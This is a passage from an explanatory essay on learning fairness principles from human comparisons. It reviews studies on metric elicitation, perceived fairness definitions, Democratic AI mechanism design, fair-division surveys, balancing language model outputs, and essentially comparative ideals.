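Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tried a simpler version on ten people, without any groups. Participants saw charts showing how pairs of breast cancer diagnosis systems performed on 100 patients, and chose the system they would want their doctor to use. The learned weights implied that a missed cancer was between 1.8 and 31 times as bad as a false alarm, depending on the participant. These weights correctly predicted an average of 91% of each person's next 15 choices. That accuracy is hard to judge because the study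 didn't test a simpler method. Always choosing the system that missed fewer cancers might also have matched many of the answers.

In interviews afterwards, all ten participants said missing a cancer was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They found it easier to compare two systems than to name a number, which is a good reason to keep the pairwise format even when the options are whole rules.

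### A short list of definitions

A designer can cut the number of questions much further by assuming that each respondent holds one of a few known definitions of fairness. *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019) used four. Demographic parity requires an algorithm to make positive predictions for the same percentage of each group. The other three require groups to have the same overall error rate, the same error rate among positive predictions, or the same false negative rate.

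The researchers recruited 100 people for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about skin cancer. Each question showed the race, gender and actual outcome of ten fictional people, along with the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants chose the algorithm they considered more discriminatory. A program selected up to 20 questions for each participant from 9,262 possibilities, each time picking the one that would best separate the remaining definitions of fairness. In simulations with questions in random order, it took at least 600 answers to separate the definitions equally well.

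Demographic parity matched the choices of 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. Most of the remaining participants' choices did not clearly match any definition. Srivastava and colleagues had instead predicted that participants would favor equal rates of false predictions for crime and equal accuracy for medicine.

Demographic parity is also the easiest of the four to check because it doesn't depend on people's actual outcomes, so participants may have chosen it to save effort. To test this, Srivastava and colleagues showed 20 more people per scenario the disparities already calculated. Demographic parity still matched the choices of 17 of the 20 in the crime scenario, but only 9 of the 20 in the cancer scenario. The researchers describe both results as majorities, but 9 of 20 is less than half, so effort may explain part of the cancer result.

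They also asked people to choose between three algorithms with different accuracy for women and men. The first was right for 89% of women and 99% of men, the second for 90% and 92%, and the third for 86% of both. The first is best by the sum and the second by maximin. The third is less accurate for both women and men than the other two, so only someone who would make everybody worse off to close the gap should choose it. Participants gave more weight to accuracy, and less to equality, when errors could affect a patient's life expectancy or a defendant's time in jail.

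Srivastava and colleagues argue that the most appropriate definition of fairness is the one that reflects people's own idea of it. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that researchers who do this kind of work claim only to describe people's views but assume that people are good judges of what is fair. The objection applies to every method of learning fairness from comparisons, including surveys that compare whole rules, which may record people's prejudices as accurately as their principles.

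### Judging rules from the inside

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) let people experience two rules before choosing between them. Four players received coins in each of ten rounds and decided how many to put into a common fund. One player always got 10 coins, and the other three got equal amounts, between 2 and 10 each. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among the players.

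Suppose the richer player gets 10 coins and contributes 5, while the three poorer players get 4 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. The researchers' three standard rules would divide it as follows.

| Rule | Pays in proportion to | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing (equal shares) | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
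| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Koster and colleagues looked for a rule that players would prefer to all of these. They recorded how people played and voted, and trained neural networks to imitate them. A learning algorithm then searched for the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. The researchers tested the winning rule on new people and used the new data to improve the simulation. Simulated voters can make as many rule-level comparisons as the search requires, which reduces the need to collect them from people, but the search then depends on how well the simulated voters imitate real ones.

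In the main test, 2,508 people played under two rules and voted for the one they wanted to use in another paid game. The learned rule won 66% of the votes against strict egalitarianism, 61% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. When the starting amounts were most unequal, it won 47% against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was too close to show a preference for either. It won 63% against human referees, even though they had trained for about an hour and earned money for each vote they won. The learned rule mostly rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half.

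Playing under a rule reveals effects that a question about one round would miss. Under strict egalitarianism, contributions fell over the ten rounds as players relied on one another's generosity. The researchers also trained a rule on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. With unequal starting amounts, that rule paid mainly the three poorer players, so the richer player soon stopped contributing and the group earned less. In votes between this rule and the one trained on imitations of real people, the latter won 57%.

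However, players voted on rules that affected their own pay. A poorer player might vote for the liberal egalitarian rule because they think it is fair or because it pays them more, and the vote doesn't show which. The method therefore finds a popular rule, which may not be the one most players consider fair.

In *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2025), 150 participants also judged divisions in which they had an imaginary share. Each participant imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure, and judged ten divisions, one at a time. Some said whether their share was acceptable, and others could keep it or swap it for another pirate's.

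The wording of the question made a large difference. People offered a swap were less satisfied than people who only had to say whether their share was acceptable. They were also significantly happier with envy-free divisions than with divisions that only gave everyone at least a quarter of the treasure by their own valuation. People asked about acceptability showed no clear difference between the two types of division. A researcher's conclusion about whether people care about envy could therefore depend on which question they were asked.

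Participants took swaps that benefited them at another pirate's expense 85% of the time when they knew only their own values, and 72% of the time when they also knew the other pirates' values. Participants also distinguished an acceptable share from a fair division. One said of an acceptable share that "it doesn't necessarily mean that it was fair for the whole crew". To learn what people think is fair for the crew, a survey would have to show them two complete divisions and ask which is fairer, preferably without making them one of the pirates.

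### Balance across many generated outputs

A language model may answer the same prompt thousands of times. If the prompt asks for a short biography of a scientist, a developer may want half of the biographies to be about women. A single biography can't meet or fail this aim, so comparing two biographies at a time can only teach the model to prefer women or to prefer men.

In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2021), Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman showed how to train a model towards a target share. They train the model towards the distribution of texts that meets the target while staying as close as possible to the original model. If 7% of the original biographies are about women and the target is half, each text about a woman must become about 13 times as likely relative to each text about a man. In their experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, the share rose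 from about 7% to over a third, short of the target.

The designer supplied the target there, but a developer could instead learn it from people by showing them two sets of ten biographies and asking which set is better. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) extends standard training methods to comparisons between groups of outputs, and reports better results for diversity and bias than comparing single outputs gives.

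Comparing sets doesn't help, though, if the learner scores a set by averaging the scores of its members. A set with one woman and one man could then never score higher than both a set with two women and a set with two men. For the same reason, a score model couldn't rank an even division of two goods above both lopsided ones. The learner needs to score the set as a whole, for example with a score that falls as the share of women moves away from one half.

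Another approach scores each output partly by what else the model has written. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a reply for being good and for differing from the other replies to the same prompt. This encourages variety but sets no target share, so it doesn't guarantee balance, and fifty biographies could differ in many ways while all being about men.

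### Asking for the principles in words

Flanigan and Si propose a way to keep local comparisons while assuming less about the respondent. The respondent first describes how the rule should and shouldn't behave, and the learner turns each principle into a formula. The respondent then makes local comparisons, which the learner uses to infer how much weight each principle has. After some answers, the respondent also gives reasons, and the learner adds any new principles to the list and reinterprets the earlier answers.

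The weights are fairly easy to learn because the learner can use the formulas to calculate how strongly each principle favours a or b in each case. In the earlier example, good 1 is worth twice as much to a as to b, and good 2 is worth twice as much to b as to a. The respondent puts a weight of 0.4 on equality and 0.6 on family, which favours a because a is a relative. For someone who averages over background rules, equality gives a lean of 1/4 towards whoever values the good more, and family gives a lean of 1/2 towards a for both goods.

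| | Equality's contribution | Family's contribution | Total lean towards a | Answers for a at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 | 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1 | 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 | 0.4 | 69% |
| Good 2 | 0.4 × (−1/4) = −0.1 | 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 | 0.2 | 60% |

A score model would give both goods to a, for an overall value of 0.6, although giving good 2 to b instead would raise the value to 0.7. A learner that knows the two principles can discover that the split is better. It can calculate from the percentages that the lean toward a is twice as strong for good 1 as for good 2, and only a weight of 0.4 on equality produces that ratio, whatever β is.

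This method fails if the two goods are identical, because equality is then perfectly inseparable and local comparisons can't reveal its weight. Comparing whole rules can put a lower bound on that weight. If the respondent prefers giving one good to each person over giving both to the relative, equality must have a weight of more than one third, which is enough to choose the best rule in this example. A practical survey could therefore combine a description in words with either many local comparisons and a few questions about whole rules, or comparisons that state running totals.

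Turning words into formulas may be the hardest part. "Everyone should get a fair share" could mean equal numbers of goods, equal benefits, or shares in proportion to need, and even people who agree on proportionality can measure it differently. Flanigan and Si suggest that the learner keep several possible formulas and ask further questions when the choice between them would change the rule. They expect people to mention their most important principles first, but nobody has yet tested this. Hosseini and colleagues cite a 2020 study that gives a reason for caution. In it, Uhde and colleagues found that people preferred different principles when they considered a problem in the abstract than when they saw concrete examples.

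### Verdicts that depend on the other options

Under some principles, how two rules rank depends on which other rules are available, so there is no fixed ranking for a survey to discover. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a polite dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take an apple if there were two. Whether the guest prefers an apple to nothing depends on what else is in the bowl. The philosopher Larry Temkin calls an ideal "essentially comparative" if how well an outcome satisfies it depends on the alternatives.

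Suppose we compare rules by people's complaints against them. A person's complaint against a rule is how much better they would do under the available rule that is best for them. The best rule is the one whose largest complaint is smallest. The table shows the largest complaint against each of three rules, depending on which rules are available.

| Rule | a gets | b gets | Only 1 and 2 | Only 1 and 3 | Only 2 and 3 | All three |
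|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | – | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 | – | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | – | 4 | 7 | 7 |

Rule 1 loses to rule 2 and to rule 3, so a learner trained only on pairwise comparisons would rank it last. But rule 1 is the best when all three are available, because adding rule 3 increases a's complaint against rule 2, and adding rule 2 increases b's complaint against rule 3. The pairwise answers contain no cycle or other inconsistency that might reveal the mistake. Temkin argues that essentially comparative ideals can also produce cycles, in which case the respondent has no complete ranking of rules.

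A designer who has a real shortlist can avoid the problem by showing the respondent all of it and asking for the best rule. But the answer may not carry over to a different shortlist, and ten rules can form 1,013 shortlists of two or more.

People also can't picture a whole rule. Nobody can read through a million kidney decisions, so the survey has to summarise them, and the summary limits which principles a respondent can apply. Error rates by group don't show whether similar patients got the same decision, and final totals don't show how long anyone waited. Adding more detail can also cause problems. Ali and colleagues noticed that after a few rounds, participants tended to look at only one of the two charts for each system. In the treasure study, people generally took longer when they could also see how the other pirates valued the goods, and some said they had struggled to weigh so many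 factors. Koster and colleagues' participants could learn what each rule was like by playing ten rounds under it, but patients can't try out two kidney allocation systems before choosing one.
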